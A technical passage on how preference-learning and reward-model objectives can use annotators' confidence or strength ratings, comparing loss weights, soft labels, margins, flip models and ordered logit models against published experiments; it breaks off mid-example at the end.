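A choice of A with a confidence of 0.75 has the same effect on the fit as three-quarters of a vote for A and a quarter of a vote for B. The rating stops changing the estimated gap when the model's probability for A equals the stated confidence c. The gap is then log(c / (1 − c)), which is 0.20 for a rating of 0.55, 1.10 for 0.75 and 2.94 for 0.95. The rating therefore acts as a measurement of the gap, and training moves the estimate towards that value from either side.

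In the example, the pushes are −0.07, 0.13 and 0.33. The vote with a confidence of 0.55 lowers A's lead from 0.50 to 0.43, even though the person chose A. This is reasonable if they were unsure because the options were close, since a lead of 0.50 implies a 62% chance of choosing A and they put it at 55%. It is a mistake if they were unsure because they were distracted, for example by a phone call.

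Soft labels also need calibration, whereas a loss weight mainly needs discrimination. Ana and Ben, the imaginary people from the last section, sorted their answers equally well, but Ana rated her less reliable answers 0.60 and Ben rated his 0.90. As soft labels, those ratings would pull Ana's pairs towards a gap of 0.41 and Ben's towards a gap of 2.20, even though the answers are right equally often. Chloe's ratings, which were all 0.75, would pull every pair towards a gap of 1.10 in favour of the option she chose.

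### A required margin

The last formula asks the chosen option to win by more when the rating is higher:

log σ(Δ − m(c)), with a push of 1 − σ(Δ − m(c)).

The program subtracts m from A's lead before working out how well the model fits the answer. If A leads by 0.5 and m is 0.5, the program pushes as hard as if the options were tied. With m(c) = 2c − 1, the pushes for the three ratings are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60.

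All three are larger than the 0.38 for an unrated answer. A guess has a margin of zero and so has the same influence as an unrated answer. Positive margins therefore raise the influence of sure answers without reducing that of unsure ones. To protect the estimate from guesses, a developer would have to use negative margins for low ratings or choose a different method.

The margin makes most sense when the rating describes how much better the chosen option is, because "much better" plausibly means that the gap is at least some amount. A rating of "very sure" does not imply a minimum gap. The traveller is certain that she prefers the ticket that costs fifty cents less, and a margin would make the program treat this trivial preference as a large one.

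The formula also doesn't fully describe a forced choice, because the probabilities of the two answers can add up to less than 1. When Δ and m are both 0.5, A has a probability of 0.50 and B has a probability of 0.27. Ordinal models of graded answers assign the remaining 0.23 to "about equal", but a forced choice doesn't allow that answer.

### The same answers under each formula

These are the pushes on A's lead when A leads by 0.5 and the person chooses A:

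| Method | c = 0.55 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Loss weight, w = 2c − 1 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Scale, β = 2c − 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flip model | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Soft label | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Margin, m = 2c − 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

When the person is confident, it makes little difference whether the objective uses a loss weight, a scale, a flip model or a soft label. These methods differ more when the person is unsure, and only the soft label can then move the model away from the option the person chose.

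The methods differ more in two harder cases. In the first, A leads by 4 and the person chooses B with a confidence of 0.75. In the second, the program collects 100 answers about the same pair, 75 for A and 25 for B, each given with a confidence of 0.75, and fits the gap to those answers alone.

| Method | Push towards B when A leads by 4 | Gap fitted to 75 votes for A and 25 for B |
|---|---|---|
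| No rating | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Loss weight, w = 2c − 1 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Scale, β = 2c − 1 | 0.44 | 2.20 |
| Flip model | 0.03 | Grows without limit |
| Soft label | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Margin, m = 2c − 1 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

If A is the better option for the person in the second case, 75% of their answers are right, so they are perfectly calibrated. Under the ordinary model, a gap of 1.10 produces this split. The loss weight does not change that estimate because every answer has the same weight. The scale doubles it because it treats the person as twice as noisy as usual, and such a person would have to value A much more to still pick it 75% of the time.

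The soft label makes the utility gap between A and B too small, while the flip model makes it too large. The soft label averages 75 targets of 0.75 with 25 targets of 0.25 to get a probability of 0.625, or a gap of only 0.51. This counts the person's uncertainty twice, once in their inconsistent choices and again in their ratings. The soft label would have been right if the person had chosen A all 100 times and said "75% sure" each time, because the uncertainty would then have appeared only in the ratings. The flip model treats all 25 votes for B as slips, so only a prior or some other restraint on the size of the utilities limits A's lead.

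Both methods use c and 1 − c as mixing proportions, but the flip model mixes the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, while the soft label takes the logarithms and then mixes them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the soft-label loss is an upper bound on the flip model's loss. It is only slightly higher when an answer is unsurprising (0.60 versus 0.58 in the running example with c = 0.75), but much higher for the vote against a lead of 4 (3.02 versus 1.35). As the contradiction grows, the flip model's loss levels off, but the soft-label loss keeps rising steadily, so a mistaken answer always has a strong effect on training.

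They also differ when an answer is a pure guess (c = 0.5), because the flip model ignores the answer while the soft label pulls the gap towards zero. A developer choosing between them therefore needs to know whether people say "unsure" because the options are close or because something interfered with their answer. If both happen, neither formula is right for all the answers.

Which table matters more depends on how the program learns. A small utility model trained to convergence on all its answers will end up near the gaps in the second table. A large reward model may see each pair only once, so the size of each update matters more than the gap it would reach at convergence.

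### Strength ratings in reward models

Language-model developers have tried several of these formulas on real ratings, but most of those ratings record preference strength rather than confidence. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of the formulas. Three to five annotators per task compared two chatbot responses and said whether the better one was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

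The researchers coded the three strengths as m = 1, 2 and 3 and trained reward models with three losses. The plain loss ignores m. The margin loss, which Touvron and colleagues introduced with the Llama 2 language model in 2023, is −log σ(Δ − m). The scaled loss, −m · log σ(Δ), uses m as a weight, so a "much better" judgement counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

The researchers trained all the models from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using a single pass through the data because further passes led to overfitting. They tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score. The plain and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores raised the results to 92.7% for the plain loss, 93.0% for the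 margin loss and 93.7% for the scaled loss.

An advantage of about one point is modest, and Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to select the models as well as to evaluate them. They compared up to four saved versions of each model, mostly those with the lowest validation loss, and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. When training started from scratch, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on hard chat comparisons and 2.7 on safety, but lost by 1.9 on reasoning.

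The researchers also used the three losses to train language models directly with DPO, and the differences nearly disappeared. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each give or take almost three points. On AlpacaEval, another test of helpfulness, the margin version scored 0.1 higher than the scaled one.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing losses in eight hypothetical cases. In one, annotators call a response much better than the alternative, but the model scores it only 1 point higher. The margin loss is then 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The researchers suggest that such a high loss for a correct ranking could lead the model away from it. But training depends on the loss's gradient, not its size. Here the gradients with respect to the score difference have magnitudes of 0.88 for the margin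 loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss, and following either one widens the gap. Any harm would have to come indirectly, from changes that affect the model's other rankings.

The pushes differ more in other cases. When the model has a "much better" response ahead by 3, the margin loss still pushes with a force of 0.50, against 0.14 for the scaled loss. When that response is behind by 3, the scaled loss pushes almost three times as hard as the margin loss. So the scaled loss concentrates training on strong preferences that the model gets wrong. This helps if strong labels are nearly always correct, but it triples the damage from each incorrect one.

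Another advantage of the scaled loss, according to the researchers, is that it gives more weight to strong labels, which they expect to contain fewer errors. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also suggest that strong labels are more reliable, but by less than the weights imply. Rough estimates from those judgements put reliability at 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. Using these values in 2c − 1 would give a slight preference about 60% of the weight of a strong one, whereas the scaled loss gives it a third.

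### What the strength labels leave untested

The HelpSteer2 comparison provides little evidence about unreliable answers because the researchers had already removed most of the visible unreliability. For each task, they kept the three annotations that were closest together. They dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. They then averaged and rounded the three scores, and dropped the 22% of tasks where the result was zero.

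These rules remove every remaining disagreement about which response is better. The scale has no zero, so if three annotators' scores are within two points of each other but differ in direction, every score must be −1 or 1. Any mixture of the two averages to a third of a point in either direction, which rounds to zero, so the pair is removed. In the 7,118 remaining pairs, all the annotations that counted agreed on the better response. The experiment therefore compared how well the three losses use the strength of agreed preferences, and could not show which of them best handles a mistaken vote.

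The filtering mattered about as much as the loss. Putting back the tasks with widely spread scores lowered the best model's result from 93.7% to 92.7%, the same drop as switching to the plain loss. Using all the annotations, including outliers, lowered it to 92.3%.

The instructions to annotators also show that the strength of a preference can differ greatly from confidence in it. Annotators should choose "slightly better" only when both responses are correct and follow the instructions, and the difference is a small one in clarity or formatting, or a matter of taste. If the responses seem tied, annotators should prefer the shorter one. An annotator can be completely sure which response is shorter, but the label will still be "slightly better", which has the lowest weight. Conversely, an annotator who believes that one response contains a serious factual error must call the other much better,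 even if they are not quite certain of the error.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the scaled loss to a much larger dataset, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. They chose it because of the 2024 result, which came from RewardBench. In the same paper they stopped using that benchmark because top models were close to its ceiling and some of its tasks contained artefacts. In some mathematics problems, for example, the good and bad responses present the final answer in different formats. The scaled loss may still be the best of the three, but its use in the larger project is not a second test of it.

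The larger dataset also shows a problem with using strength labels as weights. One company managed the annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks, and their answers clustered around "better" in each direction. A different company managed the multilingual annotators, whose average scores clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people to use the scale differently, or that the responses to multilingual tasks may have differed less in quality. If training explains the gap, the scaled loss gives one company's annotators more influence because of how they were taught to use the scale.

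### Stated confidence as a test weight

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the confidence ratings this approach needs but did not train on them. They asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 25 pairs of research proposals each, choosing the direction they preferred and stating their confidence. The program started from a model of what the field as a whole prefers, learned each person's taste from 15 of the pairs, and then predicted their choices on the other ten.

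The stated confidence entered only the score for those predictions. Each comparison received a weight of 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the person's stated probability of preferring the first proposal. For confidence between 0.5 and 1 this is the familiar 2c − 1. The program itself learned from the plain choices. (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, do use this weight in training, but they take the confidence from a small language model that labels the pairs.)

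Weighting the test answers is easier to defend than weighting the training data. If someone is almost guessing, a program that fails to predict their choice has made no real error, so the score should barely change. But fewer answers then decide the result. If a person's ratings were like Ana's, half at 0.60 and half at 0.90, the answers rated 0.90 would make up 80% of the score.

On this weighted measure, Fan and colleagues' program scored 0.693 for the real researchers, against 0.642 for the best competing method. The starting model of the field's preferences scored 0.680 before it learned anything about the individuals. With 70 test comparisons in all, the gain from learning individual preferences amounts to at most about one fully confident answer.

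Their conversion can also give a high weight to an unsure answer. It accepts confidence from 0 to 1 in the option the person chose, and the weight grows with distance from 0.5 in either direction. Someone who entered 0.2 to mean "barely sure" would therefore get a weight of 0.6, higher than the 0.4 for an answer rated 0.7. A scale that starts at 0.5, or a check for lower values, would prevent this.

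### Estimating reliability without asking

Luo and colleagues use the flip model with a reliability weight for each comparison, which they estimate from the data instead of asking the person. Their formula is the one above with w in place of c. At w = 1 the program treats the answer as correct, at w = 0.5 it ignores the answer, and at w = 0 it learns from the opposite answer. A confidence scale that starts at 0.5 has no value for that last case, because someone who thinks they probably chose wrongly would change their choice.

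Giving every comparison its own adjustable weight is risky because the program could discount any answer that does not fit. Luo and colleagues prevent this with a penalty for lowering a weight. They first train a model with ordinary DPO and compare its estimates with the recorded answers. Answers that agree with the model or contradict it only mildly keep a weight of exactly 1, while those that contradict it more strongly get a lower weight. They then retrain the model with the new weights and repeat the process. Because the penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, some settings allow the weight of a strongly contradicted answer to fall to 0.

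This worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew which answers they had reversed. When they reversed answers only on clear-cut pairs, the method flagged 95% of the reversed answers and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others.

The researchers also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model then judged its responses against those of ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means equally good:

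| Training method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Soft label, same target for every answer | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Estimated reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The soft label did worse than the plain loss, which ignores the errors, even though the researchers set the soft label's target from the true error rate. The double counting in the earlier example may be part of the reason. With 30% of labels reversed, a pair on which everyone really prefers A would settle at a gap of 0.85 under the plain loss and only 0.32 under the soft label. However, this soft label gave every answer the same confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong. A person's ratings might do better if they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

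The estimated weights gave strong results, but the experiment does not establish that finding incorrect labels is what improved the model. The method flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO did equally well overall, although its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had reversed no labels. UltraFeedback may already contain enough errors to explain that, but the gains may also come from some other effect of the changed loss.

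A method that estimates weights can also treat an unusual taste as an error. If most people in a shared dataset prefer long answers and a few consistently prefer short ones, a single model will disagree with the minority's judgements and give them less weight. The women who always declined screening in the French survey could have lost influence in the same way. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. When reversals depend on features of the options, even a minority of reversals can point the initial model in the wrong direction, and the later corrections build on that model.

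A single answer also gives any program limited information about whether that answer was reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that even a program given the true gap Δ and a 50% prior probability of reversal would misjudge whether an answer was reversed with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|Δ|)). That is 5% at a gap of 3, 27% at a gap of 1, and 45% at a gap of 0.2, so a surprising answer reveals less about its own reliability when the options are closer.

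This limit applies only to the choice itself. Someone who realizes they skimmed one response could say so, and the program could use that report to set the answer's starting weight.

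## Treating the rating as part of the answer

The five formulas above take the choice as the evidence and use the rating to decide how to handle it. The alternative is to treat both as evidence. If someone answers "A, but I'm not very sure", the program works out how probable that whole answer would be at each possible gap Δ and favours the gaps that make it most probable. An unsure answer can then be evidence of a near-tie, whereas under weighting it is only ever a weak vote. (The soft label does something similar, but the developer has to fix in advance which gap each rating stands for.)

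### One feeling, cut into bands

Suppose that a person who compares A with B feels a momentary preference

X = Δ + ε,

where ε is random noise from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose cumulative probability is σ. They choose A if X is above zero and B if it is below. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, because X is above zero with probability σ(Δ).

Now suppose that they also report how far X is from zero. They say "sure" if it is far away and "unsure" if it is close, so their answer reveals which band X fell into. The probability that X falls between two cut-points a and b is

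P(a < X < b) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ).

Statisticians call this the ordered logit model. With cut-points at −0.5 and 0.5, someone with no preference (Δ = 0) says "unsure" with probability σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.245. At Δ = 2 the probability is σ(−1.5) − σ(−2.5) = 0.107. An unsure answer is 2.3 times as likely at Δ = 0 as at Δ = 2. Discarding the answer is equivalent to treating it as equally likely at both values, so the program learns nothing about Δ from it.

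The ordered model differs more clearly from weighting when we consider the direction of the choice as well as the rating. A plain vote for A is 1.76 times as likely at Δ = 2 as at Δ = 0, so it supports the larger gap. A loss weight of 0.1 shrinks that ratio to 1.06 but cannot make the vote support the tie. In the ordered model, an *unsure* vote for A is 1.94 times as likely at Δ = 0 as at Δ = 2, so it does support the tie.

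The push on the estimated gap is also simple:

σ(a − Δ) + σ(b − Δ) − 1.

In the running example, A leads by 0.5 and the person chooses A. If they are unsure, X lies between 0 and 0.5 and the push is −0.12. If they are sure, X is above 0.5 and the push is 0.50. An unrated vote for A gives a push of 0.38, which is the average of the other two, weighted by how often each occurs. So the rating leaves the average influence of a vote for A unchanged, but it lets the program widen the gap after a sure vote and narrow it after an unsure one.

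The model also implies that sure answers are more reliable, which agrees with the results of the snack experiment. At Δ = 2, the person picks A in 92% of their sure answers and 59% of their unsure ones.

The ordered model does not protect against slips, however. If A leads by 4 and the person chooses B, the push towards B is 0.97 for an unsure answer and 0.99 for a sure one, about the same as without a rating. A developer worried about mistaken clicks would also need a flip model.

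### The most that a rating could add

Fisher information measures how much an answer contributes to an estimate. Here it equals the average squared push when the estimate is correct. It adds up over independent answers, and the variance of the estimated gap is roughly 1 divided by the total.

For a bare choice, the push is 1 − σ(Δ) when the person picks A and −σ(Δ) when they pick B. Its average square is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 at a tie. The other extreme is a perfectly fine scale, on which the person would report X itself. The band then shrinks to a single point x, and the push becomes 2σ(x − Δ) − 1. Since σ(x − Δ) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average square is 1/3, whatever the gap.

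This table also includes two realistic scales. The two-level scale has one cut-point at 0.5 on each side of zero, and the five-level scale has cut-points at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 on each side.

| True gap | Choice only | With 2 levels | With 5 levels | Perfectly fine report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.151 | 0.318 | 0.333 |

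When two options are tied, even a perfect rating adds only a third to the information in a bare choice, so 100 rated answers provide at most as much information as 133 bare choices. At a gap of 2, a rated answer can provide up to about three times as much information as a bare choice. This is because almost every answer at that gap is "A", so the choices alone reveal little about how far ahead A is, and the ratings add that information.

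This result is slightly awkward for interactive learning, because a program meant to recommend the best option mostly needs to separate the close contenders, where ratings help least. If giving a rating takes more than a third as long as answering another comparison, the program would learn more about a near-tie by skipping ratings and using the time for more comparisons of the same pair.

The scale doesn't need to be very fine. Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021), in *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, calculated how precisely this kind of model estimates its coefficients with different numbers of categories. In one of their cases, the variance fell from 8.00 with three categories to 5.24 with seven, 4.93 with ten and 4.71 with twenty. A choice plus a rating from 1 to 5, as in the vibration study, already gives ten categories.

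All these figures assume that people report their feeling without error. Real ratings are noisy, because people drift along the scale, answer out of habit, or click the middle to finish sooner. Suppose someone on the two-level scale gives the wrong rating 30% of the time, at random, while their choices stay the same. At a tie, the gain from the rating drops from 18% to 2%. An "unsure" is then only 1.16 times as likely from a tie as from a gap of 2, instead of 2.3 times. A program that still assumed accurate ratings would draw much stronger conclusions from each "unsure" than were justified. So the ordered model needs good discrimination just as weighting does, and the threefold gain is an upper limit that no real rating scale is likely to reach.

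### Learning the cut-points from data

A reward model can learn the cut-points together with the scores, so a developer does not have to guess where to put them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with labels that record preference strength on the seven-level scale of the HelpSteer datasets, so the bands run from "much worse" to "much better".

Afsharrad and colleagues object to the margin, scaled and soft-label losses because nobody has said what sort of annotator would produce labels that fit those formulas. They also object that someone has to pick the numbers by hand, such as whether "much better" should count two or three times as much as "slightly better". The ordered model addresses both objections by describing the annotator explicitly and fitting the cut-points.

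The difference shows up when a model overestimates how much better one response is. Suppose an annotator calls a response slightly better, "slightly" covers gaps from 0 to 1, and the model puts the response ahead by 3. The ordered model pushes the gap down with a force of 0.83. A margin of 1 pushes it up by 0.12 and the scaled loss pushes it up by 0.05, because both count "slightly better" only as evidence for the preferred response. The soft label, with a target of 0.75, correctly pushes the gap down, but only by 0.20.

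When the cut-points are learned, a model that already places every training answer in the right band can keep lowering its loss by stretching all the scores and cut-points together. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large cut-points. They also tried forcing the scale to be symmetric, so that "A is much better" mirrors "B is much better". The symmetric version beat the unconstrained one in 10 of 12 comparisons.

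Those 12 comparisons cover three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two training sets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two similar benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench). The symmetric ordered model had the best overall score in seven of them. The scaled loss won two, and the margin loss, the soft label and another threshold-based loss won one each. Averaged over all 12, the symmetric model scored about 2 points more than the margin and scaled losses and 4 more than the soft label, but its advantage varied widely. On RewardBench, it beat the best of the older losses by 4.1 points with one model trained on HelpSteer2 and lost by 3.9 with another. The results don't include margins of error.

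Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the strength label itself. On 448 held-out test pairs, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with about 55% and 85% on validation data. Models trained with the older losses, with cut-points fitted afterwards, were exactly right only 10.9% to 16.1% of the time. They conclude that the scores and cut-points have to be learned together. But picking one of the seven labels at random would be right 14.3% of the time, so a result of 10.9% suggests something went wrong in the later fitting, and the comparison may overstate the benefit of joint training.

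The noise tests are more relevant to confidence ratings. When the researchers shifted labels by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they shifted every label. The average with clean labels was 0.843. The model also matched its clean result when they replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones. This is reassuring if people mix up "slightly" and "much", since many one-level errors don't change which response is preferred.

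When the ordered model scored the wrong response higher on RewardBench, the average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. This result is probably less impressive than it seems, because part of the reduction could be a change of scale. Different reward models' scores have no shared unit, and a penalty on large cut-points favours a smaller scale.

### Ratings that are right on average

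A different theory keeps the soft label and gives a condition under which it is justified. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn each label into a number between 0 and 1 and assume only that, for any pair, the labels average out to the share of the population that prefers the first response. One annotator can be far off as long as the errors cancel. They compare this to the crowd at an English fair whose guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, when the ox weighed 1,198.

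Under this assumption, finer labels help because they vary less. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If labels can only be 0 or 1, 80% of them are 1, and the variance is 0.16. If annotators can also answer 0.5, they could give 60% of the labels as 1 and the other 40% as 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that less variable labels of this kind lower the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a model can fit noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee that what a model learned will hold on new data.

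They tested this with simulated labels. A large reward model supplied the "true" probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels from it that met their assumption by construction. They then trained two small models on each type of label and measured accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
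| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit came from adding the middle option. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the differences were much smaller, at half a point or less for Llama.

A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and changed the share of ties, with less clear results. Llama did best on RewardBench with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, but the gains over no ties were under two points, similar to the variation between runs. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly. Ties had a large effect on how extreme the models' probabilities were. Gemma's average loss against the true probabilities fell from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with 25% ties.

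The assumption fails for people who answer as the ordered model describes. At Δ = 2, the person from the start of this section is right in 92% of sure answers and 59% of unsure ones. These ratings are perfectly calibrated for this pair, but using them as soft labels for votes for both A and B gives an average label of 0.81, while the person prefers A 88% of the time. The program would settle on a gap of 1.45 instead of 2. This is a milder form of the double counting in the earlier example with 75 and 25 votes. For such a person, the only labels that give the right average at every gap are 0 and 1, which means ignoring the ratings.

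Liu and colleagues propose defining the labels in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This might work for judgements about a shared standard, but it changes the question from what the annotator prefers to what other people prefer. For someone choosing a vibration, the label would instead have to describe how often they themselves would choose it again.

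They also argue against modelling ties explicitly, because a reward model only has to rank responses well and extra parameters for ties are a nuisance to tune. The objection about tuning was fair for hand-tuned thresholds, but Afsharrad and colleagues have since shown that a model can learn the thresholds during training.

### Ten people who agree without being sure

*Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences* (Liu and Okatani, 2019) uses actual confidence ratings as evidence. It tests whether a neural network ranks pictures of materials the way people do, for instance by which of two objects looks glossier. For each pair, the test requires θ, the probability that a person picks the first image.

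The obvious estimate is the share of people who picked it. This breaks down when everyone agrees, because θ becomes 1 and a single disagreement by the network makes its whole ranking "impossible" for a human. So for pairs on which five people had agreed, Liu and Okatani asked ten more and had them rate their confidence as "not", "somewhat" or "very" confident. They assumed that these answers correspond to a 50%, 75% and 100% chance of making the same choice in future. With q₀, q₁ and q₂ as the probabilities of the three ratings, this gives

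θ = ½q₀ + ¾q₁ + q₂,

and if all ten people pick the first image, the program looks for the values that maximize θ¹⁰ × q₀^n₀ × q₁^n₁ × q₂^n₂, where n₀, n₁ and n₂ count the ratings. If two people are not confident, four are somewhat confident and four are very confident, θ comes out at about 0.84. The ratings alone would give 0.80 and the votes alone would give 1.

Liu and Okatani considered deleting every answer below "very confident" but decided against it. People can disagree about a pair because they hold firm but different opinions, or because they are unsure and their choices fluctuate. Deleting unsure answers would remove the second kind of pair, such as a plastic cup and a glass mug that look about equally glossy, where the uncertainty is informative.

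The argument is good, but the experiment does not test it, because it compares four ways of training the network rather than estimates of θ with and without the ratings. The 50–75–100 conversion is also a guess, and the top value looks too high, given that people reverse some confident choices even between snacks. Another problem is that "very confident" describes what the same person would choose next time, whereas θ describes what other people would choose. For example, ten people can be certain that one vase is more beautiful while an eleventh is just as certain of the opposite.

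### When "unsure" means "I cannot judge"

The discussion so far has taken "unsure" to mean "these two are about equal to me". The traveller is also unsure when she guesses between two timetables she can't read, but her guess is no evidence of how far apart the trains are. If the program treats it as evidence of a near-tie, it will move its estimates for the two trains closer together, even though the trains may be hours apart. It is right to down-weight this kind of answer, and the best weight is zero.

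Confidence can mislead in the other direction too. Like a required margin, the ordered model would infer a large gap from the traveller's certainty about the cheaper ticket. It assumes that every comparison is equally noisy, but comparing two prices involves hardly any noise.

Many datasets don't distinguish between the two meanings of "unsure". The middle label in Afsharrad and colleagues' general model covers responses that the annotator finds about equal *or* cannot decide between. Liu and Okatani let their first five annotators answer "unable to decide" and discarded any test pair that received even one such answer. They then removed the option when they asked about confidence. Their "not confident" answers are therefore more likely to be near-ties than those in a typical dataset, though discarding those pairs may well have removed some real ties.

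In chatbot comparisons, some pairs evidently produce far more ties than the gap between them would predict. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, lets users declare a draw. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted these votes with Rao and Kupper's (1967) model. This is the three-band version of the ordered model, which predicts a tie when the felt difference is below a threshold and a win or loss otherwise. With one threshold for all chatbots, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the threshold differ between pairs of chatbots cut those errors about a hundredfold.

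Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three datasets in which draws made up 30 to 40% of the votes. Rating systems normally respond to a draw by moving the two chatbots' ratings closer together. Skipping that step improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by a relative 0.5 to 3%, depending on the rating system. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely when the user's question was very easy or highly objective. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a draw was.

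Whether this seriously undermines the near-tie reading depends on what Δ stands for. If two chatbots of very different ability are asked for the capital of France, their answers are about equally good. A draw is then good evidence that the answers are close in quality, but poor evidence that the chatbots are. A reward model that scores individual answers can still use the draw, but anyone ranking the chatbots should be much more careful with it.

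### Telling the two meanings apart

A program can allow for both meanings with a mixture. Let λ be the probability that the person cannot judge a pair, in which case they say "unsure" and pick at random. Otherwise they follow the ordered model. The probability of an unsure answer is then

P(unsure) = λ + (1 − λ) × [σ(0.5 − Δ) − σ(−0.5 − Δ)].

With λ = 0.2, this comes to 0.40 at Δ = 0 and 0.29 at Δ = 2. The ratio in favour of a tie drops from 2.3 to 1.4, and at λ = 0.5 it is only 1.1. Under the mixture, the interpretation of each answer also depends on the person's other answers. With λ = 0.2, an unsure answer has a 51% chance of meaning "I cannot judge" if the options are tied, but a 70% chance if the other answers put the gap at 2. In the running example, where A leads by 0.5 and the person makes an unsure choice of A, the push shrinks from −0.12 to −0.06. In effect, the program down-weights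 the answer as evidence of a near-tie, not as a vote for A.

The program can't estimate λ from votes on a single pair unless it already knows the cut-points. Suppose someone says "unsure" about a pair 40% of the time and otherwise splits evenly between A and B. Two explanations fit these answers equally well. The person may be unable to judge in a fifth of cases, with cut-points at ±0.5, or may always be able to judge but use "unsure" more freely, with cut-points at ±0.84.

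The explanations give different rates of "unsure" answers on pairs with a large gap. At Δ = 5, the person who uses "unsure" freely would say it about 1% of the time, and the person who often can't judge would still say it 21% of the time. A developer can therefore estimate λ by including some pairs that the person's other answers show to be far apart, such as their favourite vibration against one they have rejected repeatedly, and measuring the share of unsure answers on them. The estimate applies only to pairs like those tested, however, because the traveller can read most timetables and has trouble with only a few.

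Asking a second question is more direct. After an unsure answer, the program could ask the person to choose between "they are about equally good" and "I can't tell which is better". It could also supply the missing information, by replaying the vibrations or translating the timetable, and then repeat the comparison. Someone who was unsure because the options were close should stay unsure, while someone who lacked information should now form a preference.

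A forced choice after a tie tests whether a coarse scale has hidden a preference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this with a language model as the judge, using 3,662 pairs in which the judge had scored both responses the same but a reference measure rated one higher. When asked to compare the two directly, the judge picked the better response 78.5% of the time. People may behave differently, but the same check is easy to run on them. If their forced choices after "about equal" agree with their later choices well over half the time, the middle band is too wide and the scale needs another level. An even split would be inconclusive, since true ties and blind guesses both produce one.

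## When weighting by confidence biases the estimate

Weighting answers by confidence can give the wrong estimate of the utility gap, however many answers the program collects. This happens when the weight is answer-dependent, meaning it tends to differ according to which option the person chose, even for the same pair. A loss weight is still the easiest method to add to existing training code, because it needs no cut-points and no model of how people use the scale.

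### The size of the shift

Suppose someone compares A and B many times and chooses A in a share p = σ(Δ) of their answers. Their answers for A get an average weight of w₊ and their answers for B get an average weight of w₋. If the estimated gap is d, an answer for A pushes it up by w₊(1 − σ(d)) on average, and an answer for B pushes it down by w₋σ(d). The estimate settles where the two balance:

p · w₊ · (1 − σ(d)) = (1 − p) · w₋ · σ(d).

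Rearranging gives σ(d) / (1 − σ(d)) = [p / (1 − p)] × [w₊ / w₋], and taking logarithms gives

d = Δ + log(w₊ / w₋).

For example, suppose the person chooses A 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.90 when they choose A and 0.75 when they choose B. The rule w = 2c − 1 turns these into weights of 0.8 and 0.5:

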